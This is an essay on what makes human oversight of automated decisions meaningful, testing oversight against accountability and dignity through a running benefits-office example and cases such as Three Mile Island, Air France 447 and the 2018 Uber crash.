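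Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues put the rate at 55 per cent in a conference abstract. People choosing between two applicants will often agree with an AI by chance, so this figure does not prove that they deferred to it. The lack of difference between the two AIs is more telling. Some overseers also made the opposite error, overriding the fair AI in favour of the groups they preferred. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not bias by nationality.

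These overseers caught too few unfair recommendations and wrongly overrode some fair ones. Poor sensitivity may not fully explain this. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness. Such overseers lack a fitting intention, and training them to recognise bias would not supply it.

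## Testing oversight meant to secure accountability

Oversight meant to secure accountability is meaningful if a person who understood a decision and could have refused it must answer for it to a body that can question, judge and sanction them. Good error correction does not guarantee this. An overseer can correct hundreds of wrong decisions without anyone learning who made the corrections or why, which leaves a claimant with no one to question.

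### Accountability, responsibility, liability and explanation

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional body or a superior.

The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties but are still good at getting people redress, and bad publicity can end a career. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Accountability also requires more than transparency. If a benefits office publishes figures on all its refusals, nobody is accountable for those refusals unless a particular body examines the figures and can demand answers.

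People often use "accountability" for three other things as well:

| What is at issue | The question | An answer in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Who must explain the decision to a body that can question, judge and sanction them? | The caseworker, before a tribunal |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame or praise for it? | A developer who knew of a fault and hid it |
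| Legal liability | Who must pay or bear a penalty in law? | The office, which owes the claimant the missing money |
| Knowing why | What produced this result? | The system counted one month's pay twice |

The answers in the table suggest that all four can lead to different conclusions in a single case. The caseworker who confirmed this refusal might have to explain it to the tribunal even if the screen hid the payslips and the caseworker deserves no blame.

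Philosophers disagree about how accountability relates to responsibility. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, describes a prominent view that people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for. Helen Nissenbaum holds that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, pet or machine of theirs has done, even if they are not responsible for it. Nissenbaum's view fits Bovens's definition better, because a tribunal can require a caseworker to answer for a refusal before anyone knows whether the caseworker was at fault. The questioning helps the tribunal find out.

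Davidovic cites LIME, a tool that estimates which features of a case most influenced a model's output, as an example of software that can help explain a decision. It might show that the refusal depended mainly on the claimant's income, which would help the tribunal find the double-counted pay. But Davidovic says nobody can yet hold a machine responsible in any meaningful sense. Lechterman reports a partly opposing argument by Floridi and Sanders, who think an AI can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Modifying a faulty system is sensible, but it is a repair rather than a sanction. Even if a language model answered the tribunal's questions fluently, the tribunal would still need to know who chose to rely on the system and whether they had good reason to.

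### The knowledge-and-authority test

Oversight passes the accountability test for a given decision if there is a named person for whom four things are true:

1. They know what the system does and where it tends to fail.
2. They have the authority and the time to refuse its result.
3. They know, when they decide, that they will have to answer for the result.
4. They face a body that can question them, judge their answers and sanction them.

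The required knowledge is practical. A caseworker need not understand the system's mathematics, but should know, for example, that it often misreads one format of payslip. Otherwise the caseworker can only tell a tribunal that the computer recommended a refusal, which the tribunal could have learned from a printout. (The "tracing" condition from the weapons debate makes a similar demand.)

Authority matters because it determines whom the forum should question. If a manager has forbidden caseworkers to depart from the system, a caseworker who is asked why they confirmed a decision can honestly say they had no choice, and the tribunal should then call the manager.

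Authority is of little use to overseers without time to check decisions. If checking a file properly takes 20 minutes, the caseworker can check only 480 of the 1,000 claims in their 160 hours a month. They can therefore give a proper account of fewer than half the decisions, even if their name is on all of them. Some overseers have far less time. Wagner cites a figure of 12 seconds for an EU border guard to judge whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner also discusses police officers who search air passengers picked out by an algorithm. The officers can in theory ignore its suggestions, but Wagner thinks they are highly unlikely to do so.

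The overseer also has to know in advance that they will have to defend the decision. Someone who learns this only after a complaint will have had no particular reason to keep notes, ask for missing documents or object to the workload. Bovens observes that people often anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust their conduct to it, although whether this makes decisions more accurate is a separate question.

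Finally, accountability depends on whom the overseer answers to. The Australian staff who reviewed Robodebt notices answered to managers who rewarded volume. Lechterman describes a similar mismatch at the World Bank, which Grant and Keohane found to be highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. A caseworker who answers only to a supervisor with a monthly target is accountable for speed. If the office wants someone to answer for refusals, the body that person answers to must be able to compare a refusal with the benefit rules and the facts of the claim.

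The forum also needs a standard to judge by. Lechterman argues that accountability can check whether a standard was met but cannot determine what the standard should be. This is a smaller problem for benefit claims, where legislation sets most of the rules, than in areas such as hiring, where people disagree about which choices are fair.

### Accountability without overrides

An overseer can pass this test without ever overriding the system. If the system makes no errors in a month, a caseworker who has time to read every file and is free to refuse any result will rightly approve them all. A tribunal could still ask the caseworker about any of those decisions and get an informed answer.

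Suppose instead that several reviewers share one login. Together they correct 80 of the 100 wrong decisions and overturn none of the right ones, a far better result than the careful caseworker's. But when a claimant appeals against one of the remaining 20 errors, nobody can establish which reviewer confirmed it, so no individual reviewer is accountable for it, though the office may be accountable as an organisation.

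Oversight can also secure accountability when its results are bad. If a caseworker confirms all 100 wrong decisions despite having the knowledge, authority and time to refuse them, the tribunal can ask for reasons, find those reasons inadequate and impose a sanction.

A lack of overrides can still raise doubt about whether reviewers have the authority to override results, because managers may have forbidden it, as some did in Poland's employment service. An auditor who finds no overrides should ask what happened to the last person who tried to override a result, and whether overriding takes more paperwork than confirming. If nobody has tried, the office could run a drill to see whether an override takes effect.

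The best way to test what the overseer knows is probably to rehearse the questioning. The office could draw 20 of the caseworker's decisions at random and have someone from outside the team ask which facts mattered, how the system might have got the case wrong and what would have led the caseworker to refuse. The questioner could include a few files that show the opposite of the result the caseworker approved. If the caseworker defends those just as fluently, they are making up reasons on the spot.

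A caseworker can sign a decision without being meaningfully accountable for it. The same is true of giving a written justification, if the system drafts it and the caseworker only clicks "accept". An office can even make someone face questions and punishment for a decision when that person lacked the knowledge or power to be fairly held responsible for it.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sponges

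In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this last arrangement after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish also writes that operators tend to become "liability sponges", who soak up liability for something they did not control. The two terms overlap, but "moral crumple zone" draws attention to whom the blame protects.

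One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Cooling water was actually draining out through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the filter problem that started the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed it primarily to human error. The operators did make errors, but they were acting on wrong information, which resulted from other people's design choices.

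Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, is a harder case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up into a stall when he should have lowered it. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But the controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. The plane's angle also became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which resumed whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The pilots had authority throughout but lacked a usable picture of the situation.

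Elish adds that the rules for certifying autopilots make this kind of blame likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If an accident then arises from the interaction between the two, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A benefits office could create the same effect with a contract stating that its system only "recommends" and that the caseworker decides, which would make every wrong decision the caseworker's by definition.

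Blame does not always stay with the operator. Airbus and Air France denied criminal liability for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash and blamed pilot error, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 a Paris appeals court reversed this and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The two courts disagreed despite years of investigation and access to the flight recorders, which suggests that it is hard to divide responsibility between an operator and the makers of a system.

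In the third case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver was in the car to watch the system and take over if necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the timing from the official investigation. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. By Wagner's figures, a driver needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. Uber's software had also disabled the car's original safety features. Elish reports that these would probably have stopped the car in time.

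The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone, and bore some blame. But Chiodo and colleagues report that she was held criminally liable and Uber was not. Wagner suspects that companies keep drivers in such cars partly to reassure the public and partly so that a specific person will be liable after an accident.

Not every failure creates a moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians' screens indicated that no dose had been delivered, and the patients' pain was the only sign otherwise. Investigators traced the overdoses to a software error, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that these accidents became public only after months of inquiry had assigned the fault. By contrast, after a sudden, highly publicised accident, people often blame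 the operator first.

The knowledge-and-authority test distinguishes a moral crumple zone from real accountability. A caseworker in a crumple zone faces a tribunal, and may have expected to, but lacked the knowledge, authority or time to do better. Punishment is therefore poor evidence that oversight secures accountability. The EDPS similarly warns that adding a human should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

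Wagner argues that the law can encourage such deflection through "binary liability", the habit of regulating either human or machine decisions but neglecting mixtures of the two. Special rules for fully automated decisions may not apply once a human approves each result. An organisation can then escape those rules by adding someone who approves everything, and that person may become liable for decisions the machine effectively made.

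### Three kinds of human-in-the-loop set-up

Chiodo and colleagues try to make the human's part in a decision precise by borrowing from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. They model an automated system as a program that can pause and consult an "oracle", a source of answers outside the program. Here the oracle is the human. A "real query" is a question whose answer can make a difference to which results the program may still reach. Stopping the program altogether does not count as a result. Depending on how many real queries there are, they distinguish three kinds of set-up:

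| Set-up | Real queries | Formal counterpart | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | A total function, which gives a result whatever the human thinks of it | The caseworker can stop a letter but not change it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | A many-one reduction, in which the human's answer is the output | The caseworker can turn a refusal into an award |
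| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | A Turing reduction, in which the program can use each answer in its next steps | The system asks about rent, illness and odd payslips as it works through the claim |

Trivial monitoring can be crucial for safety, despite its name, because it lets a human stop something dangerous. But Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because it lets the human influence the decision at more points and learn more about how the system reaches it. They admit that it is hard to tell which set-up an office really has. For example, a program could ask the caseworker 20 questions and ignore all the answers.

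They also sort the ways a set-up can fail into five categories, which help in deciding whom a forum should question. The machine may fail, for instance by misreading a payslip, which is a matter for the developer. The workflow may fail because a manager allows too little time. The interface may fail because a designer has left the payslips off the screen. The human may fail through fatigue, bias or lack of courage. Outside pressures, such as a law with an impossible deadline, may also cause failure. The Uber crash involved all five, so an inquiry into the operator alone would examine only one of them. The external failure in that case was the company's escape from accountability.

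Their most controversial claim is that explaining a result unavoidably trades off against attributing responsibility for it. More queries break one large "black box" into smaller ones, so people can see more of the reasoning. But more queries also mix the human's answers with the machine's calculations, which makes it harder to tell which caused a failure. This can produce a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human meets the conditions for being held responsible. With trivial monitoring or an endpoint action, the human's contribution is clear, but most of the process stays hidden.

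The difficulty is real but may be avoidable. If the system asks the caseworker 20 yes-or-no questions about a claim, there are over a million possible sets of answers. But if the office has recorded the answers and the program is deterministic, as it is in the formal model, an investigator can change one answer at a time, rerun the program and see whether the refusal becomes an award. That takes only 20 runs. The method fails if a changed answer leads to new questions that nobody answered, or if two answers were each enough to cause the refusal, so changing either one alone makes no difference.

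Even when the causes are hard to separate, the office can require a named caseworker to review the whole exchange and answer for the final result. The trade-off therefore threatens moral responsibility more than accountability to a forum, as long as the caseworker can understand the exchange. An endpoint action makes attribution clear, but that attribution can be wrong. Because everyone can see that the caseworker pressed "confirm", it is easy to overlook the people who decided what the caseworker would see.

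### How observers assign blame

The people in a forum may not divide blame according to who had knowledge and authority. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested this with 199 US participants acting as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

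In the first round, 36 per cent of the participants put some of the blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, they often gave some of it to the user or the victim rather than all of it to the company. This "leakage" occurred in 27 to 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. But even by the lowest estimate, people who can no longer blame the AI do not automatically blame the organisation behind it instead.

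Another experiment, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), looked at people who received advice before making a selfish or generous choice. When they followed selfish advice, observers gave a human adviser an average responsibility score of 37.8 and an AI adviser 35.7. For generous advice, the scores were 37.5 and 35.0. When people defied the advice, the scores for human and AI advisers did not differ significantly. Following an AI therefore shifts slightly less responsibility to the adviser than following a person does, but the effect is tiny, with the type of adviser explaining less than half a per cent of the variation in scores.

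Neither experiment involved a professional whose job is to review a system's decisions, and observers might hold a caseworker to a stricter standard than an ordinary user. Studies of self-driving cars also give reason not to generalise. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. If observers' reactions depend this much on the situation, an office should decide who is accountable for what before a failure occurs.

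### Whether the organisation should answer instead

Many critics of human oversight would say that accountability belongs with the organisation that deploys the system, and that the caseworker is the wrong person to question. The benefits office chose the system, set the workload and decided what appears on the screen. It can also repair the system and compensate claimants, which the caseworker cannot. Crootof and colleagues give this view some support when they urge lawmakers to regulate the whole human-machine system and not just insert a person into it.

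Bovens writes that policies and decisions pass across so many desks that outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what, which is known as the problem of many hands. A court can avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself accountable. Holding the person at the top accountable for everything, or every member accountable for the whole, also avoids it, but these two strategies can punish people out of proportion to what they did. Bovens considers it morally more adequate to judge each official by their own contribution, which also stops officials from hiding behind the organisation.

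Holding only the organisation accountable has another weakness. The Paris court could fine Airbus and Air France at most €225,000 each, a symbolic amount for companies of their size. A fine on a public benefits office would come out of public money, and the manager who set an impossible workload might never have to explain that workload.

The better reply to the objection is that several people can be accountable for different parts of the same decision. The caseworker can answer for how they read the file and whether they used their power to refuse. The manager can answer for the workload and targets, the director for buying the system and keeping it in use, and the developer for the system's faults and for whether they warned the office about them. The knowledge-and-authority test applies to each of them. A director who has never seen the system's error rate, or who cannot suspend the system,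 is no better placed to answer for it than an overworked caseworker.

Compensation needs separate treatment. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a claimant €10,000, and a court puts 60 per cent of the fault on the office, 30 per cent on the developer and 10 per cent on the caseworker. Under proportionate liability, each pays only their own share, so the claimant loses €3,000 if the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can recover the full €10,000 from any one of them. This protects the claimant, who in practice usually sues the office, but in principle it could leave a caseworker with a tenth of the fault liable for the full amount. Some US states reduce this risk by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant who bears most of the fault.

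Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that misplaced blame costs victims less. Jurors might, however, adjust their findings of fault to get the payout they want. In the last part of the experiment, the researchers explained such rules to some participants and showed them what each division of fault would cost. The participants rarely moved their findings across the threshold at which liability changes. A 2026 Colorado law instead divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, in discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision.

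Chiodo and colleagues look for a model in British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often been exposed to asbestos by several employers, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each negligent employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A court could similarly divide liability for an entangled decision by how much risk each party had contributed. But Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within months. The Compensation Act 2006 made each negligent employer liable for the whole loss, so that victims could still recover full compensation if a former employer no longer existed.

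Sharing accountability can also dilute it. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct is often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". People who each hold a small share of accountability may all expect someone else to explain a decision. The office can prevent this by recording in advance who answers for which part of a decision and to which body. The record should also state what each person can refuse or change, because clearly assigning responsibility to someone without that power makes them a liability sponge.

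## Testing oversight meant to respect dignity

A claimant can be correctly refused, with an official ready to answer for the decision, and still have grounds for complaint. Suppose a benefit is open to people with an income of up to €1,200 a month. Marta's bank records show €1,660, and the system refuses her. She explained on the form that €400 of this was a loan from her sister, which the rules do not count. That leaves €1,260, so the refusal is correct and a tribunal would uphold it. But if nobody read her explanation, the office considered her bank records without considering what she had to say. Several lawyers and philosophers think this can wrong her even when the decision is correct.

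### How a right decision can wrong someone

Dignity is hard to define, as Crootof and colleagues admit. They describe it as respecting individuals and letting them exercise basic freedoms, including the freedom to determine their own lives. One way to violate it is objectification, or treating a person as a thing. They cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists seven forms: using someone as a tool, denying their autonomy, disregarding their experience and feelings, and treating them as inert, as interchangeable, as something one may violate, or as something one can own.

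Most of these do not fit a benefit refusal. The office does not own Marta or use her as a tool. "Interchangeable" fits better, since anyone with the same bank records would have received the same letter. But fairness requires an office that applies rules to treat like cases alike, so the complaint has to be that the office judged her by the records alone when she had more to say.

JURIST's *Can Algorithms Respect Human Dignity?* (2026), a commentary on predictive justice, argues in constitutional terms that the state must treat people as subjects of rights and judge them as individuals, not reduce them to objects of administrative calculation. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects to reducing people to datapoints. The idea goes back to Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In 2006 the German Constitutional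 Court relied on human dignity to strike down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances, and some opponents of autonomous weapons make a similar argument. Refusing someone a benefit is very different from killing them, so the principle alone cannot show that leaving a form unread violates anyone's dignity.

A more specific argument concerns the "data shadow", the image of a person in an organisation's records. Bygrave's *Minding the machine* (2000) examines a 1995 European directive that gave people a qualified right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. When the European Commission proposed an earlier version in 1990, it argued that people lose influence if institutions with extensive profiles of them decide solely on the basis of this shadow. Bygrave adds that the shadow is thin and often misleading, yet threatens to replace the person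 as the authority on who they are.

The danger grows when the data come from someone other than the applicant. Offices used to collect most of the facts from the applicant during the assessment. Bygrave expected them to rely increasingly on other organisations' databases, until they could decide without asking the applicant anything. Marta's data shadow came from her bank, and only she could correct it.

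Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, found that European law developed a right to human involvement in order to protect dignity, while US law promoted full automation as fair and objective. Crootof and colleagues draw on Jones for the argument that automated decisions deny people the chance to push back and define themselves at critical moments, leaving them stuck with other people's descriptions of them.

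The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt explains that that description is never the only possible one, because any record of what a person has done supports several computations, each of which yields a different identity. The €400 in Marta's account could be income, a debt or a sign that her family supports her, and she is in the best position to tell the office which. This is an objection to any decision that leaves her out, including one by a human who looks only at the bank records.

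Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make a different argument, that a judge should be someone who could stand in the judged person's place. Judges who are vulnerable to the same process have reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I", and their judgements become a form of self-rule. The main example is the criminal jury, because any juror could one day be a defendant. An AI could not, so they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, stress that this is a reason for humans to keep making some judgements even if machines become better by every utilitarian measure.

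The caseworker could lose their job and apply for the same benefit, so the condition holds in the benefits office. But it may have little effect there, because an official with a secure post may never think about changing places with Marta, and the condition doesn't require them to read her form.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the view that a human in the loop protects dignity. In the strong version, a decision is less objectifying simply because the overseer is human. In the weak version, which they find more palatable, the overseer protects dignity through specific actions, such as fitting the decision to the affected person's circumstances or giving that person a way to contest it.

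Role-reversibility supports the strong claim, as does Bygrave's suggestion that being judged by a machine can itself be an insult, at least when the person had no reason to expect it and the organisation cannot justify it. The arguments from the data shadow and from self-definition mainly support the weak claim, because their objection is to a process in which the person has no part.

Taken literally, the strong claim cannot distinguish good oversight from bad, because a caseworker who clicks "approve" on every file is as human as one who reads them. Its defenders have to add that the human must actually judge the case. For example, a juror who signs a verdict that a computer reached has not judged a fellow citizen. Both claims therefore require an overseer who engages with the case, and they differ only on whether a machine that did the same things would be good enough.

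### The attention test

Attention to the individual means considering a person's own circumstances and what they say, with readiness to be moved by them. Oversight passes the attention test for a given decision if a human does three things:

1. They consider this person's file, including any statement the person has made.
2. They are ready to be moved by it, so that some relevant fact or reason the person might have offered would have changed their decision.
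3. They give the person reasons that refer to what the person said.

In Marta's case, the caseworker passes the test by reading about the loan, deducting the €400, and writing to her that her remaining income was still €60 over the limit. A letter stating only that her income exceeds the limit would be true, but she would have received the same letter if she had left the form blank.

A caseworker can be open to persuasion and still follow the rules. When the rules determine the outcome once the facts are clear, a claimant's statement can change only the caseworker's findings of fact, such as which payments count as income. If the rules contain vaguer terms, the statement can also affect how the caseworker applies them. For example, if a claimant loses money for missing an appointment without "good reason", an account of a sick child is relevant to whether the reason was good. The caseworker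 should not favour the claimants who write most movingly, because that would penalise people who write badly.

The reasons show the claimant what became of their statement. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who regards giving reasons as a mark of respect and "a way of opening a conversation rather than forestalling one". Marta can reply to the letter about the €60, for instance to point out that the office has counted a tax refund. She mainly needs the reasons to answer what she wrote. A tribunal needs reasons too, but it may want them to explain how the system works and why the caseworker trusted it.

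An office could test whether a caseworker is ready to change a decision because of a claimant's statement by using ten pairs of closed or invented files. The files in each pair would be identical except for the statement, which would include a fact that should change the result in one version and nothing relevant in the other. The caseworker should receive the two versions weeks apart, so as not to recognise them. If the caseworker reaches the same decision on both versions of every pair, the statements are having no effect. Including a few moving but irrelevant statements would show whether the caseworker responds to reasons or only to emotional appeals.

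Letters are much weaker evidence, because a language model can write a warm paragraph about Marta's sister even if no human has opened the file. To find out whether the caseworker considered the loan, an auditor should ask them about it and compare the answer with the file.

### Power, timing and appeals

Marta wrote her statement to influence a decision, and it cannot do that if it reaches only a caseworker who has no power over the outcome, even one who is kind and understands her situation. If the caseworker has to refer changes to a supervisor, the arrangement still passes the test as long as the supervisor weighs what the claimant said, but it fails if the supervisor returns every referral unchanged whatever the file contains.

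There are good reasons to give the claimant this attention before the decision. The argument from self-definition concerns a person's part in making the decision, and at a later hearing they have to undo a description that has already been used to decide their case. A reviewer who starts from a refusal may also look for grounds to keep it, and the claimant has no money while waiting for the review.

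An appeals process helps only the people who appeal. Suppose the office refuses 300 of its 1,000 claims in a month and 30 people appeal. Even if every appeal brings a full and sympathetic hearing, nine in ten of the refused claimants get no attention. Some of them may have been content not to appeal, but others may not have understood the letter or may have been too ill to answer it.

An appeal could be enough if it is easy to request, the refusal does not take effect until someone has heard the claimant, and the reviewer considers the claim afresh. A review can easily fail to meet this last condition. Bygrave points out that under the 1995 directive, an organisation that received a valid objection had to critically review the criteria behind its automated decision, but did not have to change or add to them. Under that rule, the benefits office could have concluded that its income limit was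 sound without reading about the loan.

### Why neither accuracy nor a changed outcome is required

A reviewer who knows that the system misreads one format of payslip might correct 40 refusals in an afternoon without reading a single claimant's statement. This corrects errors very well but involves no attention to the individual. Marta's caseworker may consider everything she wrote and still change nothing. The test is whether something she could have said would have made a difference, which the actual result does not show.

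Attention can make decisions worse, as when the less skilled bail judges gave too much weight to a defendant's out-of-state address. Such an overseer might pass the attention test but fail the error correction test.

Accuracy still matters somewhat to dignity. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, thinks respecting people's dignity involves assuring them that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination. A caseworker who repeatedly writes thoughtful letters that get the claimant's income wrong has probably not considered the files very carefully.

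### Human faces without human influence

An office can also imitate attention by putting a human in front of a decision that the human cannot affect. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate the question of whether a human influences a decision from the question of whether one appears to. This gives four combinations:

| | A human influences the decision | No human influences it |
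|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to** | Manifest humanity: the caseworker hears Marta and decides | Skeuomorphic humanity: the caseworker reads out a refusal they cannot change |
| **No human appears to** | Faux automation: the caseworker decides, but Marta gets a standard computer letter | Full automation: the system decides, and Marta knows it |

A skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep from an older technology after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. In skeuomorphic humanity, the leftover feature can be a real person. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a US vehicle registration office who turns someone away for having a digital insurance card when the rules require a paper one. The clerk's presence suggests that a good argument or an emotional appeal might work, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. Brennan-Marquez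 and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch, because the human calms people without offering them real recourse.

This may be worse for dignity than an automated decision that is openly disclosed as one. Marta could spend half an hour explaining her finances to a caseworker who cannot use any of it, and then give up because she believes that someone has heard her. If she had been told that a computer made the decision, she might have gone straight to the appeals form.

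Someone with no power over a decision can still deliver it considerately. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss a 2019 case in which a US family was upset that a hospital used a robot to tell a patient he was dying. A human doctor was speaking on the robot's screen, so the family was objecting to how the patient was told, not to an automated prognosis. A benefits office could likewise have someone telephone people with bad news. If the caller admits to having no power over the decision and names a person who does, the office is offering a courtesy without presenting it as a hearing.

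Software can create the same false impression without a messenger. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention pedestrian crossing buttons that do nothing, and systems that pause before answering so that users think the system is deliberating. A benefits office could hold every refusal for three days to suggest that somebody had thought about it, or add a comments box to the form and never read the comments.

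Faux automation causes the opposite problem. A caseworker may deduct the loan, see that Marta is still over the limit and send the standard letter. Marta got the consideration she wanted but can't tell from the letter, and she may blame a computer for a person's decision. The office could solve this by adding a sentence saying that a caseworker had considered the loan.

### Human offices that process people as cases

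Human officials often give people no attention either. Huq objects that the dignity argument assumes, without evidence, that a human decider respects people more than a machine does. In mass systems such as welfare, a human may rank an applicant in moments. The applicant has to reveal their failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike them or be prejudiced against people like them. Huq thinks an impersonal machine that doesn't judge anyone's character may often be kinder.

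Part of this objection does not undermine the attention test, because an official who ranks people in moments also fails it. Oversight for any purpose requires enough time for each case. The point about exposure is harder to answer, because attention itself can be humiliating. The caseworker cannot consider Marta's circumstances without learning about her debts, and someone who claims on grounds of mental illness may not want any stranger to read the details.

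The office could respond by offering human attention without imposing it. Claimants who preferred the automated system could then use it, provided they knew that a human was available and lost nothing by asking for one. The 1995 directive allowed something similar. Bygrave notes that countries could let each person decide whether to use the right.

### Whether people feel respected

Experiments can test part of Huq's doubt by asking people how they regard different deciders. Crootof and colleagues describe one by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But the kind of decider mattered far less than whether the data were gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party.

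That result supports the data-shadow argument better than the strong claim. People apparently care who or what makes a decision, but care more about what it is based on. If so, the office might gain more legitimacy by asking Marta about her income than by having a human read her bank records. Legitimacy is not quite the same as respect, though, because someone can accept a decision as legitimate and still feel that nobody listened.

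Some people object to automation as such. Huq quotes research by Reuben Binns and colleagues in which some participants thought it unfair in principle for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data. One complained of "reducing a human being to a percentage". Huq also cites a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. The survey is weak evidence of objections to automation, because virtual care can mean a video call with a human doctor.

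Research on procedural justice, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, links the chance to be heard by an official to greater later compliance with the law. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged this evidence in 2017. Even if the effect is real, it mainly shows that hearings are useful to the state. Crootof and colleagues observe that a human could make a decision appear more legitimate even if the reasons they give are inaccurate.

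Feeling heard is not enough to pass the attention test, because a friendly clerk with no power can leave Marta satisfied. She can also be furious after dealing with an attentive caseworker, if the caseworker sends her a standard letter. An office could test how well its claimants can tell whether they received real attention by randomly assigning them to three groups. The first would get the system's decision with a notice that a computer made it, the second would hear the same decision from a caseworker who cannot change it, and the third would deal with a caseworker who can. The office would then ask everyone whether somebody had considered what they wrote.

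A trial with nearly 400 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent answering yes. If people felt equally heard whether or not the caseworker had power, satisfaction scores could not be evidence of attention. Afterwards, the office would have to tell the truth to those who met a powerless caseworker and give them a proper review.

### Whether the strong view is out of date

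According to Crootof and colleagues, Zarsky sets out the view that people deserve to be treated as fellow persons but rejects its stark application to automated decisions as "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Huq similarly suspects that what seems dehumanising now may seem sensible and mundane to the next generation. If so, the demand for a human might be little more than an aesthetic preference about how to deal with the state.

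Customs affect what counts as an insult, and Bygrave's version of the strong claim partly allows for this. Under this version, whether an automated decision significantly affects someone depends on both the person's own sense of injury and whether many others would find the reaction reasonable. If most people came to expect machines to decide benefit claims, this kind of insult could largely disappear.

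The weak claim does not depend on customs in the same way. Marta's statement cannot affect the decision if neither a person nor a computer takes it into account, no matter how used to computers she is.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq considers whether overall accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the character of state action or wider social effects could justify a right to a human decision, and concludes that none justifies a general one. Huq also observes that the law seldom protects participation for its own sake. Defendants in US criminal trials may represent themselves, but Huq treats this as a by-product of the right to choose who speaks for them. Legislatures change people's rights without hearing each person, and the Supreme Court turns away cases without explaining why. The state could not function if it had to give full reasons for everything.

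These examples show that the state may sometimes act without hearing people, but something may still be lost when it does. A statute applies to everyone, whereas a refusal concerns Marta's own money and facts that she knows best. Huq accepts that the US constitutional guarantee of due process covers at least some welfare decisions. Huq also admits to having perhaps no complete answer to the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, who argues that the law's moral claim to citizens' allegiance depends partly on their taking part as responsible equals.

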